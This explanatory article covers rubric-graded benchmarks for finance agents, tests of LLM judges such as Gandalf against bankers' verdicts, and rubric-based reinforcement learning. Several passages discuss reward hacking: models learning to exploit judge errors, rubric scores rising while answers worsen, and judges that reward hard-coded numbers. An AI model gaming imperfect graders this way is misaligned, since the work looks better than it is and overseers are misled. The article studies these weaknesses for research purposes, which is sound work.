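- A labelled section of assumptions comes first on the worksheet.

The second and third criteria paraphrase ones in the real rubric, where they have weights of 5 and 10. The other two are invented, but they follow instructions in the request. A fifth criterion, "The first discount period is half a year", would fail the uniqueness test, because a workbook with the wrong first period would lose points twice for one mistake.

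### Criteria that agents failed

The paper prints a few of the judge's verdicts on two tasks. In one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the Uber valuation. In the other, a merger model, GPT-5.4 had to work out whether buying General Dynamics would raise Raytheon's (RTX) earnings per share. The four failed criteria are all critical, each with a weight of 10.

| Task | Criterion, shortened | What the judge found |
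|---|---|---|
| Merger | The balance sheet balances on every sheet and in every period | Assets exceed liabilities and equity by $1,802 million, because the agent left out the stake of outside shareholders |
| Merger | Calculated and forecast values are formulas | One net income figure is a typed-in number |
| Uber | Calculated and forecast values are formulas | The workbook contains no formulas at all |
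| Uber | Enterprise value is $84,508.5 million, within 5% | The workbook gives $174,712 million |

The merger model shows that a rubric can catch errors an outcome check might miss. The agent calculated that the deal would raise earnings per share by 15.2%, close to the banker's 14.5%. The workbook might well have passed a check on that number alone, but its balance sheet didn't balance, and it scored 54% on the rubric.

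The formula criterion, which has the same wording in both rubrics, is less satisfactory. Checking for formulas is sensible, because a banker who changes the purchase price needs the rest of the model to update, but the criterion grades the whole workbook with a single yes or no. The merger model failed because of one typed-in cell and lost the same 10 points as the Uber workbook, which had no working formulas. Splitting the criterion by section of the model would distinguish these cases but make the rubric even longer.

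More seriously, the enterprise value criterion appears to pass the reviewers' tests but may depend on a judgment call that the request left to the agent. The request sets the discount rate and a 2031 value for Uber of 15 times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). As printed in the paper, it sets no growth rates or profit margins. The banker assumed that revenue would grow by 7% a year, after growing by 18% in 2024. The agent assumed 12.5% growth in the first year and much wider margins later. As a result, its EBITDA forecast for 2031 was $19,957 million, against the banker's $9,770 million, which explains most of the difference in the valuations.

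The agent's forecast may be too optimistic, but unless the task's input files supplied the growth rates and margins, the criterion penalizes the agent for differing from one banker's forecast for Uber. The criterion seems to fit a single human output, which is similar to the problem the reviewers guarded against with AI outputs. A fairer approach might use one criterion to check that the valuation follows from the stated assumptions and another to check whether those assumptions are defensible.

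Some of the other criteria test conventions that a banker would know without being told. When Lau and colleagues added explanations of such conventions and more formatting guidance to the requests, the agents' scores rose significantly. Broken formulas and contradictory figures remained, so Lau's team doesn't attribute every failure to missing context.

### Comparing the scores with bankers' judgments

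The researchers then tested whether the rubric scores matched what bankers thought of the deliverables. In the first test, 21 bankers made 172 evaluations of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without using the rubrics. They rated each deliverable from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send to their boss as it is). Nothing got a 5, so the researchers counted a 4 (needs only light edits) as acceptable.

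They then looked for the score that best separated acceptable from unacceptable work, using the relative risk:

relative risk = P(acceptable, given a score of at least T) / P(acceptable, given a score below T)

The best score threshold was 80%. Deliverables above it were 3.35 times as likely to be rated acceptable by a banker as those below it. A banker was 3.68 times as likely to rate a deliverable acceptable when another banker had done so as when the other had not. By this measure, the score predicts a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's rating does.

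That is a fairly low bar, because when one banker gave one of the better ratings, another agreed well under half the time. The researchers chose the 80% threshold because it gave the best result on these same evaluations, so the ratio would probably be lower on new ones.

A ratio also doesn't show how many of the high-scoring deliverables were acceptable. If 10% of the deliverables below the threshold were acceptable, a rate 3.35 times as high would mean that about 34% of those above it were acceptable, and the other two-thirds would still need more than light edits. GPT-5.4 scored above 80% on 16% of the tasks. Lau and colleagues call this its pass rate, but it doesn't measure the share of its work that bankers would accept.

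In the second test, bankers compared two deliverables for the same task without knowing which model had made each one. The table shows how often they preferred the deliverable from the higher-scoring model, excluding ties.

| Models compared | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 100% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

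The first pair is an easy test, because GPT-5.4 scored far higher than Grok 4 on the benchmark (58% against 31%). In the pair with Opus 4.6, which scored 53%, the scores still matched most of the bankers' overall preferences, but on formatting they did no better than chance. The sample is also small. The 75.9% figure is 22 out of 29 decisive comparisons, which is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 88%. It's also unclear whether "the model with the higher overall *Score*" means the higher score on that task or on the whole benchmark. If it means the whole benchmark, the test shows that bankers usually preferred the higher-scoring model, but not that the rubric can pick the better of two particular files.

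Lau and colleagues say the weak match on formatting is by design, because the senior bankers wanted accuracy to count for more. When they went back and asked the bankers about things they might have overlooked, many admitted they had missed important checks, such as whether key values were formulas or typed-in numbers. This is a good argument for rubrics, since a quick human comparison can miss flaws that make a financial model unusable. But it also makes the preference test harder to interpret, because if bankers' preferences are unreliable when they disagree with the rubric, their agreement with it is not very strong evidence either.

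The weights are harder to validate. When the researchers recalculated the results with every criterion weighted equally, only the third and fourth of the nine models, which had scored 53.6% and 53.2%, swapped places. The ranking barely depends on the weights, so it can't show whether the bankers' weights are better than equal ones.

### How a high score can hide a fatal error

One disastrous mistake barely lowers a score averaged over 150 verdicts. Suppose a rubric has 30 critical criteria weighted 10 each, 40 major ones weighted 5, 50 minor ones weighted 3 and 30 nice-to-have ones weighted 1, for a total of 680. A workbook that fails only one critical criterion, for example because its balance sheet doesn't balance, scores 670/680, or 98.5%. Lau and colleagues warn that even work scoring above 95% may not be fit for a client.

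Raising the critical weight from 10 to 100 would make the mistake more visible, but other criteria could still compensate for it. BankerToolBench therefore also reports the share of tasks on which a deliverable meets every critical criterion. Bankers reviewed all of these criteria to confirm that failing any one would make the work unacceptable to share with clients. GPT-5.4 met them all on just 2% of tasks. Since it scored above 80% on 16% of tasks, roughly seven out of eight of those high-scoring deliverables had at least one critical failure. Some of these failures will be the judge's mistakes, as its verdicts match bankers' on about 88% of criteria. A deliverable that meets every critical criterion may still not be ready to send, because enough smaller flaws can also make it unusable.

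*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. This benchmark from Mercor, which also recruits experts through its own marketplace, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Its rubrics have 1 to 10 criteria, with an average of about 4 overall and 3 for banking. Experts include only criteria that are essential to the task, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. In one task, the agent must report a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. For 92 of the tasks, the rubric has only one criterion, which makes it close to an ordinary outcome check.

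All-or-nothing scoring is easy to interpret, but it ignores partial progress. In an example from Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, an agent that gets five of a merger model's eight required outputs right fails the task but still earns partial credit in a separate average, the mean score. The best agent in the original tests, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks, with a mean score of 39.5%. Mak, Suresh and colleagues later tested newer models in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 passed 30.0%, with a mean score of 48.5%. Vidgen and colleagues suggest that the mean score can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress.

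The rule is only practical for short rubrics. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all of 3 criteria 86% of the time and all of 150 criteria about 0.05% of the time. But a short rubric leaves most of the work unexamined. When Lau and colleagues showed APEX-Agents and another benchmark to their bankers, the bankers objected that incomplete rubrics could give high scores to unusable work. The objection matters less for APEX-Agents than it would for BankerToolBench, because 133 of the 160 banking tasks in APEX-Agents require only a message, not a file.

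Vidgen and colleagues also checked their rubrics by having experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks do 96 of them from scratch. This turned up minor problems with the prompt, rubric or metadata in 10% of cases. Doing a task independently tests its rubric in a way that review alone can't. For the Uber task, for example, it would show whether a second banker also gets a figure within 5% of $84,508.5 million.

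*Bank-World* (2026) combines weighted criteria with mandatory checks. In a legal benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a deliverable can meet every criterion and still get no credit if it contains a serious hallucination. This rule also covers invented facts that the rubric's author didn't anticipate, as long as the judge can detect them by checking the source documents.

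### A small training test

Lau and colleagues also tested whether their rubric scores could be used to train agents. They used two small open models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B, and split the 100 tasks into 80 for training and 20 for evaluation. Each model made 16 attempts at every task. They stored these attempts and trained only on them, because running an agent and grading its files was too slow to repeat as the model improved.

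BankerToolBench tests two training methods, DPO and Dr. GRPO. DPO pairs the highest-scoring attempt at a task with the lowest-scoring one and trains the model to favour the first. Dr. GRPO compares the scores of all the attempts at a task. Neither can learn from a task on which every attempt gets the same score, which ruled out 20 of the 80 training tasks for the 4B model. Partial credit gives dense feedback only if the model is good enough to earn some, and more than half of all attempts scored exactly zero, even with over 100 criteria per task.

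On the held-out tasks, training multiplied the 4B model's average score by up to 13 and the 32B model's by up to 5, so the models weren't just memorizing answers. But both had started near zero. A model that scores near zero often fails to produce a usable file, and learning to save a workbook in the right folder would be enough to meet many of the easier criteria. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the same rewards would improve the financial judgment of a model that can already produce a decent workbook.

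The result also comes from a single split of the tasks, with only 20 held out. The researchers looked through the trained models' runs and found more tool use and no sign of reward hacking. But they don't rule out reward hacking, because the judge passes about 19% of the criteria that bankers say are unmet, and a model could learn to exploit those errors.

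## BankerVerifierBench: testing the judges that read an agent's files

BankerToolBench's scores depend on a judge called Gandalf, which examines workbooks and slides and decides more than 100 criteria for most tasks. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Gandalf and three other judges against bankers' verdicts. They released those verdicts as a dataset called BankerVerifierBench. Gandalf won, but the test was run by researchers at Handshake AI, the company that built both Gandalf and BankerToolBench.

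### What text leaves out

A spreadsheet cell can hold a formula as well as the number it produces, but a program that converts the workbook to text may keep only the number. Lau and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-5.4 had to model Datadog buying PagerDuty under three ways of paying for it. The agent did the arithmetic in Python and wrote only the results into the workbook. The workbook scored 22 out of 100, but as plain text it could look much like a working model.

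Charts can fail to reach the judge in the same way. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge at the data company Scale AI that received the text and tables of a financial memo but none of its charts. The memo was the reference answer, yet the judge gave it only 0.5. It also marked the chart criteria as correct while noting that it couldn't verify them. Once the team added a vision model to read the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The new set-up also caught a memo in which an agent had charted a loss as a gain.

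Some results are recorded outside the agent's documents. To check whether the agent emailed a client, for example, a judge has to look in the mail system, because even a well-written draft doesn't show that the email was sent.

When an agent's work is text, the best judges already do about as well as people. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 pairs of an agent's text output and a criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. On research reports, the best model reached 94.7% and human annotators 94.5%. On the trajectories of coding agents, which are about seven times as long, the best model reached 89.4% and the annotators 90.5%. The researchers had first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible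 to verify, which made the task easier for both models and annotators.

### The bankers' verdicts

Dücker and colleagues drew 24 tasks at random from BankerToolBench and took one run of each, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. Two bankers independently graded every criterion using the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer settled the disputes and corrected other verdicts where necessary.

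In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 average about 29% and 47% on BankerToolBench as a whole, so the selected runs may be better than typical ones. The figures aren't fully comparable, though, because the benchmark averages give critical criteria more weight.

A judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single flaw. The researchers therefore use F1 on the unmet criteria as their main metric. With Gemini 3 Flash as its model, Gandalf found an average of 716 of the 831 unmet criteria, missed 115, and wrongly failed 111 criteria that were met:

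F1 (unmet) = 2 × 716 / (2 × 716 + 111 + 115) = 0.864

A judge that always answered "met" would score 0 on this metric, and one that always answered "unmet" would score 0.504.

### Four ways to check a workbook

If a criterion requires every calculated value in a workbook to be a formula, the four judges would look for the evidence in different places.

AutoRubric, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, reads the agent's trajectory but never opens the workbook. Agents usually build workbooks by running code, though, and the trajectory shows whether that code wrote formulas or numbers. AutoRubric makes a separate model call for each criterion, to keep the judge's opinion on one from influencing the next, and each call includes the whole trajectory.

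Archipelago, the judge released with APEX-Agents, compares the file system before and after the run to find which files changed. An extraction service turns the changed documents into text, and a model then reads the text once for each criterion. Lau and colleagues argue that this method can't check formulas, because extraction replaces them with their values.

Agent-as-a-Judge, which other researchers introduced earlier, does open the files, but it uses its own tools and follows a fixed workflow. It plans, locates files, reads them and reaches a verdict.

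After the agent finishes, Gandalf copies the agent's workspace and launches a second agent, which has a terminal, a file editor and access to the environment's tools but can't alter the original work. The second agent receives the task, the first agent's final message and the criteria. It decides which files to open and what code to run for each criterion, then returns a verdict with its reasoning and evidence. When it graded the Uber valuation in BankerToolBench, for example, it ran a script that counted the formulas in the worksheet and found none.

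The documentation for *Gandalf the Grader* also describes two safeguards. The judge never sees the weights, and the program withholds the overall score if any criterion still lacks a verdict after a retry.

### Accuracy and cost

The table shows the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the model behind all four judges. The cost covers grading all 24 tasks once.

| Judge | Evidence | Cost | Wrong verdicts |
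|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | files, with checks it chooses itself | $9.81 | 9.2% |
| Archipelago | extracted text of changed files | $46.73 | 10.3% |
| AutoRubric | trajectory | $80.92 | 11.1% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | files, through a fixed workflow | $53.25 | 18.5% |

Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference within the margin of error. So flattening files into text did less damage here than Lau and colleagues' argument would suggest. One likely reason is that many criteria state an expected value, such as an enterprise value within 5% of a given figure, and extraction preserves those values. AutoRubric also came close to Gandalf without opening any files. Access to the files is not enough to make a judge accurate, since Agent-as-a-Judge opens them and had an F1 of only 0.702.

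The results can change with the choice of model. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf's F1 rose to 0.892 and Archipelago's fell to 0.765. Archipelago made far more false rejections with GPT-5.4 than with Gemini, perhaps because GPT-5.4 treats whatever it can't find in the text as missing. The judge at Scale AI made the opposite mistake and passed the charts it couldn't see.

Gandalf's clearest advantage with Gemini 3 Flash is its lower cost. Grading can cost more than the work being graded. The agents' 24 runs cost $14.36, and grading them with AutoRubric cost 5.6 times as much. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task because it sent about 357,000 tokens (word pieces) for every criterion. The researchers stopped that test early.

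Gandalf saves money by grading about half a rubric in one session, so it doesn't have to reopen the files for each criterion. The researchers varied the number of criteria per session:

| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Reducing the batch size helped slightly down to 16 criteria, but smaller batches only added cost. Peng and colleagues also found that batching saves money but lowers accuracy somewhat. With 8 criteria per session, Gandalf costs nearly as much as Archipelago, which grades one criterion at a time. Much of the fivefold saving therefore seems to come from batching rather than from how Gandalf inspects files.

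### Two judges with the same F1 can give different scores

A newer model doesn't necessarily make a better judge. Gandalf had an F1 of 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol and 0.883 with the older, cheaper GPT-5.4-Mini. Its highest F1 was 0.895, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the researchers ran that test only once, and it cost about five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash.

GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3 Flash have similar F1 scores but make very different errors. Of the 831 unmet criteria, GPT-6.1-Sol passed about 22 and Gemini 3 Flash passed 115. Of the criteria that were met, GPT-6.1-Sol failed about 266 and Gemini 3 Flash failed 111. Overall, GPT-6.1-Sol marked 56% of the criteria as met, while Gemini 3 Flash marked 66%, the same share as the bankers. Switching a benchmark's judge from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol would therefore lower the reported score for identical work by ten percentage points.

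Which judge is better depends on its use. Dücker and colleagues point out that passing bad work can reinforce it in training, while failing good work may slow learning but doesn't reward mistakes. A strict judge may therefore be safer for training even if its scores are too low. Some of its extra rejections could also be correct, because the bankers may have overlooked flaws.

### Was it the design that helped?

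The researchers built Gandalf on the principles that a judge should choose its own checks, work in the same environment as the agent, and receive written guidance about the field. In these tests, the guidance was a single document of banking conventions and inspection advice for all 24 tasks. Gandalf was the only one of the four judges to receive it, which looks like an unfair advantage.

The researchers tested Gandalf with and without the guidance, and with and without the tools that look up market data and company filings. F1 stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 in all four combinations, and none of the differences was distinguishable from chance. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it found more of the real flaws but also raised more false alarms, and the two effects cancelled out in the F1.

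The lookup tools may have been redundant because the agent's own downloads are already in the workspace and many criteria contain the value to look for. The tools and the guidance could matter more for rubrics that don't state these values. So far, there is no evidence that either makes the judge more accurate, and the study doesn't isolate how much Gandalf gains from choosing its own checks.

RewardKit, a separate judge that also works inside the agent's environment and chooses its own checks, provides some indirect evidence for the overall approach. With GPT-5.4-Mini, RewardKit had an F1 of 0.884 and Gandalf 0.883. Gandalf was measurably ahead with only one of the four models tested, by 0.012, and RewardKit was 24% to 44% cheaper with all four. Gandalf beats three judges of older or simpler design, but RewardKit is better value.

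### Which checks go wrong

The researchers used a language model to sort the criteria into nine types by what a judge has to do to check them. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts for each type, again with Gemini 3 Flash.

| Type of check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure | 522 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 11.8 |
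| Inspect layout and style | 406 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Compare a stated value with its source | 399 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Confirm that required parts exist | 322 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 227 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| Check labels and titles | 223 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Check disclosures and arguments | 129 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 9.3 |
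| Check dates and sequences | 123 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Apply accounting conventions | 113 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |

All the judges are fairly good at finding a stated number or a required section. They struggle to trace a value from one sheet or file to another, and Gandalf does this slightly worse than two judges that never open the files. This is a serious weakness for finance work, where a figure on a slide has to match the financial model behind it. In one presentation described by Lau and colleagues, an agent gave the same company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. Gandalf caught that contradiction, but it gets about one in seven of these checks wrong.

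Layout is about as hard as tracing and accounts for more of the criteria. Together, the two make up about a quarter of the criteria but almost half of Gandalf's errors.

### Checking messages and calendars

The second dataset, OpenClaw, has 396 criteria across 24 tasks and tests judges on the work of personal-assistant agents. These agents send messages, arrange calendars and book services, so a judge has to establish what changed in the systems they used. Handshake AI hasn't released the dataset, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

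Gandalf had the highest F1, 0.955, at a cost of $7.68, while AutoRubric reached 0.934 for $1.43. An agent can send a message only through a recorded tool call, and the trajectory that AutoRubric reads includes both the call and the system's response. Reading the trajectory may therefore be better value for this kind of work.

Archipelago, which had nearly matched Gandalf on the bankers' files, scored only 0.842. It wrongly failed about 80 of the 160 criteria that the agents had met, probably because it looks for changes in documents, and an agent can send a message or create a calendar event without changing a document.

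These F1 scores are not comparable with the banking results. The agents failed 59.6% of the OpenClaw criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion unmet would score 0.747.

### Why the earlier test gave different figures

Lau and colleagues had already tested Gandalf on 13 BankerToolBench tasks, also with Gemini 3 Flash. They reported that it matched the bankers' consensus on 88.2% of criteria, while two bankers matched each other on 84.6%. In BankerVerifierBench, the bankers' rate was higher, at 92.1% compared with 90.8% for Gandalf. Some of the figures below are calculated from the papers' published counts and rates.

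| | 13-task test | BankerVerifierBench |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 1,356 | 2,464 |
| Criteria met | 58% | 66% |
| Agreement between two bankers | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Judge's agreement with final labels | 88.2% | 90.8% |
| Judge's F1 on met criteria | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Judge's F1 on unmet criteria | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Unmet criteria that the judge passed | 18.6% | 13.8% |

On the same metric, the judge did slightly better in Dücker and colleagues' test than in the earlier one by Lau and colleagues. The headline F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because Lau and colleagues' 0.901 is for met criteria and Dücker and colleagues' 0.864 is for unmet ones.

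The main change is that the bankers agreed with each other much more often. Neither paper explains why. BankerVerifierBench uses different deliverables and a revised version of the benchmark, whose criteria may be clearer.

The claim that the judge outperformed the bankers in the earlier test has the same flaw as the Japanese comparison with physicians, because it scores only the judge against a consensus. Against the same consensus, the two bankers scored 90.9% and 85.8%, and the judge scored between them. For BankerVerifierBench, Dücker and colleagues don't report how well each banker matched the final labels. If the senior reviewer had changed only the disputed verdicts, the bankers would average about 96%. The reviewer also made other corrections, so the actual average could be lower, but Gandalf is probably still less accurate than a typical banker.

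The judge's errors in the earlier test were also uneven. It passed 13.2% of the unmet criteria on technical correctness, but 39.6% of those on following instructions. An agent that ignores part of its request therefore has a good chance of being passed on that criterion anyway.

Errors at these rates may not matter much for ranking models. Lau and colleagues added random errors to the benchmark's verdicts at the rates they had measured. They repeated this 500 times, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 came first and second every time. But the simulation treats the errors as independent, so it wouldn't reveal a judge that consistently favours one model's style of work.

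### Does a more accurate judge train better agents?

Dücker and colleagues didn't train any agents, so they can't say whether Gandalf's higher F1 would lead to better ones. Lau and colleagues suggest that the judge is already good enough for training because its accuracy is above about 85%, a bar they take from *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026). Those three researchers also worked on BankerVerifierBench. However, the current version of their paper says that its results don't establish a general threshold.

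Plesner and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on simple Python problems, where software tests can show whether a program works. With accurate test results as the reward, the model's best score was 0.900. They then replaced the tests with a judge that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. The score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single training run, but the choice of judge can clearly make a large difference.

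The pattern of the errors also seems to matter. In one experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers had a 10% chance of reversing every test result for all the attempts at it. The model still reached 0.891, because training went in the wrong direction on only about one problem in ten and the other nine outweighed it. When they instead reversed individual test results at the same 10% rate, the score fell to 0.854.

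In both experiments, the errors were random and changed every time the model returned to a problem, but a judge's mistakes can be far more regular. For example, if a judge never detects typed-in numbers, it will reward them at every step of training, and the agent won't learn to stop using them.

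## Rubrics as Rewards: training a model on rubric scores

Most training on rubric scores follows *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI published in 2025 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions in medicine and science, using a rubric score as the reward. The model wrote single answers rather than acting as an agent, but researchers have since applied the method to agents.

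### One training step

Every prompt has its own rubric, and a training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues use 16.
2. A judge, in their case GPT-4o-mini, checks each answer against the rubric.
3. The judge's verdicts become one score per answer, from 0 to 1.
4. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

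The AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the value of an answer depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. This value is called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of the answer, so even if the judge marks the diagnosis right and the dosage wrong, the update pushes the probability of both in the same direction.

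### Why partial credit matters

Suppose that four attempts to value a company all arrive at the wrong figure. An outcome check gives each of them 0, while a rubric tells them apart:

| Attempt | Outcome check | Advantage | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.23 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.23 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.61 |

The rubric scores have a mean of 0.45 and a population standard deviation of 0.218, so D's advantage is (0.8 − 0.45) / 0.218 = 1.61. The exact values depend on which type of standard deviation is used, according to *OR Else* (2026). With the sample standard deviation, D's advantage would be 1.39.

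With only the outcome check, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing. With the rubric, training makes attempts like D more likely, even though D is wrong too. That helps if the criteria reward progress towards a correct valuation, but if they mostly reward tidy formatting, the model will learn that instead. Scale AI has since documented a case in which rubric scores rose while the answers got worse.

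Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores of 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.48 would give exactly the same four advantages. When attempts are nearly equal, small judging errors can therefore decide which ones the training favours. Dr. GRPO, the variant used in the BankerToolBench training test, leaves out the division.

Groups with identical scores are common on hard tasks. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite questions as search queries. When the reward was whether the search found the answer, only 6.5% of groups had any variation in score. Every rewrite failed in about 18% of groups, so every rewrite must have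 succeeded in most of the others, and in both cases the pass-or-fail reward gave the model nothing to learn from.

The researchers then tried a graded score for the search results, which raised the share of usable groups to 41%. Adding a rubric raised it to about 44%. The rubric had four criteria, which they derived from experts' comments on roughly 100 rewrites. The table shows how often the top three search results contained the answer.

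| Query | Answer in top three |
|---|---|
| Original question, not rewritten | 71.9% |
| Rewritten by prompting a model, no training | 67.9% |
| Trained on pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Trained on the graded search score | 71.9% |
| Trained on the graded score and the rubric | 74.0% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that density alone is not enough. The pass-or-fail reward had not improved the rewrites. The graded score improved them by four points, but only to the level of the original questions. The rubric added two more points, probably because of what its criteria measured, since it added few usable groups.

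Training can also combine the two kinds of reward. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study that used outcome checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, which worked better than using either alone.

### Writing criteria from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 prompts in each field, far too many for experts to write a rubric for each. They gave a language model (o3-mini or GPT-4o) the question and a reference answer, and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. They set four principles for the rubrics:

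- The criteria should draw on expert guidance. The reference answer, by a human expert or a stronger model, supplies the key facts, reasoning steps and conclusions.
- They should cover several kinds of quality, including accuracy, logic, completeness and style, as well as common mistakes.
- Each criterion should have a label that shows its importance: essential, important, optional or pitfall.
- A judge should be able to check each criterion on its own, without outside knowledge.

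For a question about kidney stones, an essential criterion might be that the answer "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality". The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, barely above the minimum, so they may cover less than the second principle suggests.

Documents can take the place of reference answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Their judge had access to supporting material that the model in training never saw. After GRPO training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to those documents. This is evidence that the model learned more than how to score well with its judge.

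### Adding up verdicts or giving one rating

Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways of turning a rubric into a score. In one, explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether each criterion is met, and a program calculates the weighted share of criteria met. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation needs only one judgment per answer, but nobody can trace a low score to a particular criterion, and factors outside the rubric can influence the rating.

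Implicit aggregation worked better than fixed weights in Gunjal and colleagues' tests. They think this is because a judge can balance the criteria differently for each prompt.

The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The explicit formula relies on positively worded pitfalls, but under the prompt for generating rubrics, pitfalls are meant to describe the mistake itself, such as "Does not mention identifying (B) as the correct answer". If that wording went into the formula unchanged, an answer would gain 0.8 points for leaving out the correct option. A judge giving an overall rating would be more likely to understand the criterion's purpose. Later projects have used explicit aggregation successfully, so the method may not have been the problem.

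### Results in medicine and science

The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions where guessing would score 25%. These are the results from the first version of the paper:

| Model or training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 23.6% | 36.0% |
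| One rating, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| One rating against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Generic criteria, the same for every prompt | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Explicit, criteria by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Explicit, criteria by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Implicit, criteria by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Implicit, criteria by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The best rubric reward improved the score by 28% in medicine and 13% in science, relative to a reward based on a single rating without a rubric. The ICLR version reports gains of 31% and 7%. The science result is weak in both versions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the increase from 34.1% to 38.6% is about nine questions, and two of the four prompt-specific rubric rewards did worse than the single rating.

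The comparison also favours the rubrics because their criteria came from reference answers, which the judge giving the plain rating never saw. When the judge could compare each answer with the reference, a single rating did almost as well as the best rubric. So most of the benefit in this experiment could have come from the reference answers rather than from dividing them into criteria.

A second experiment separates the two effects better. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on others from the same benchmark:

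| Training method | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Here the rubrics helped even without reference answers, and combining the two worked best. The generated criteria worked about as well as the physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric reward as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the two scores, 32.0% and 31.7%, are practically the same.

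Rubrics as Rewards also tested rubrics with parts removed. Generic criteria gave 29.0%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics written for each prompt. Scores were slightly higher without the weights or without the pitfalls. In this test the judge gave a single overall rating and saw the weights only as text, so the result is weak evidence of how much weights matter when the scores for each criterion are explicitly summed.

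### Small judges

A judge has to grade every answer in training, so using a small one saves compute. To see whether rubrics help small judges, Gunjal and colleagues took thousands of good medical answers and had o3 write a deliberately worse version of each. With a rubric, judges of all sizes more often rated the good version higher, and the smallest ones improved most.

They also used judges of different sizes in training. The table gives the scores of the resulting models.

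| Judge | With rubric | Without rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
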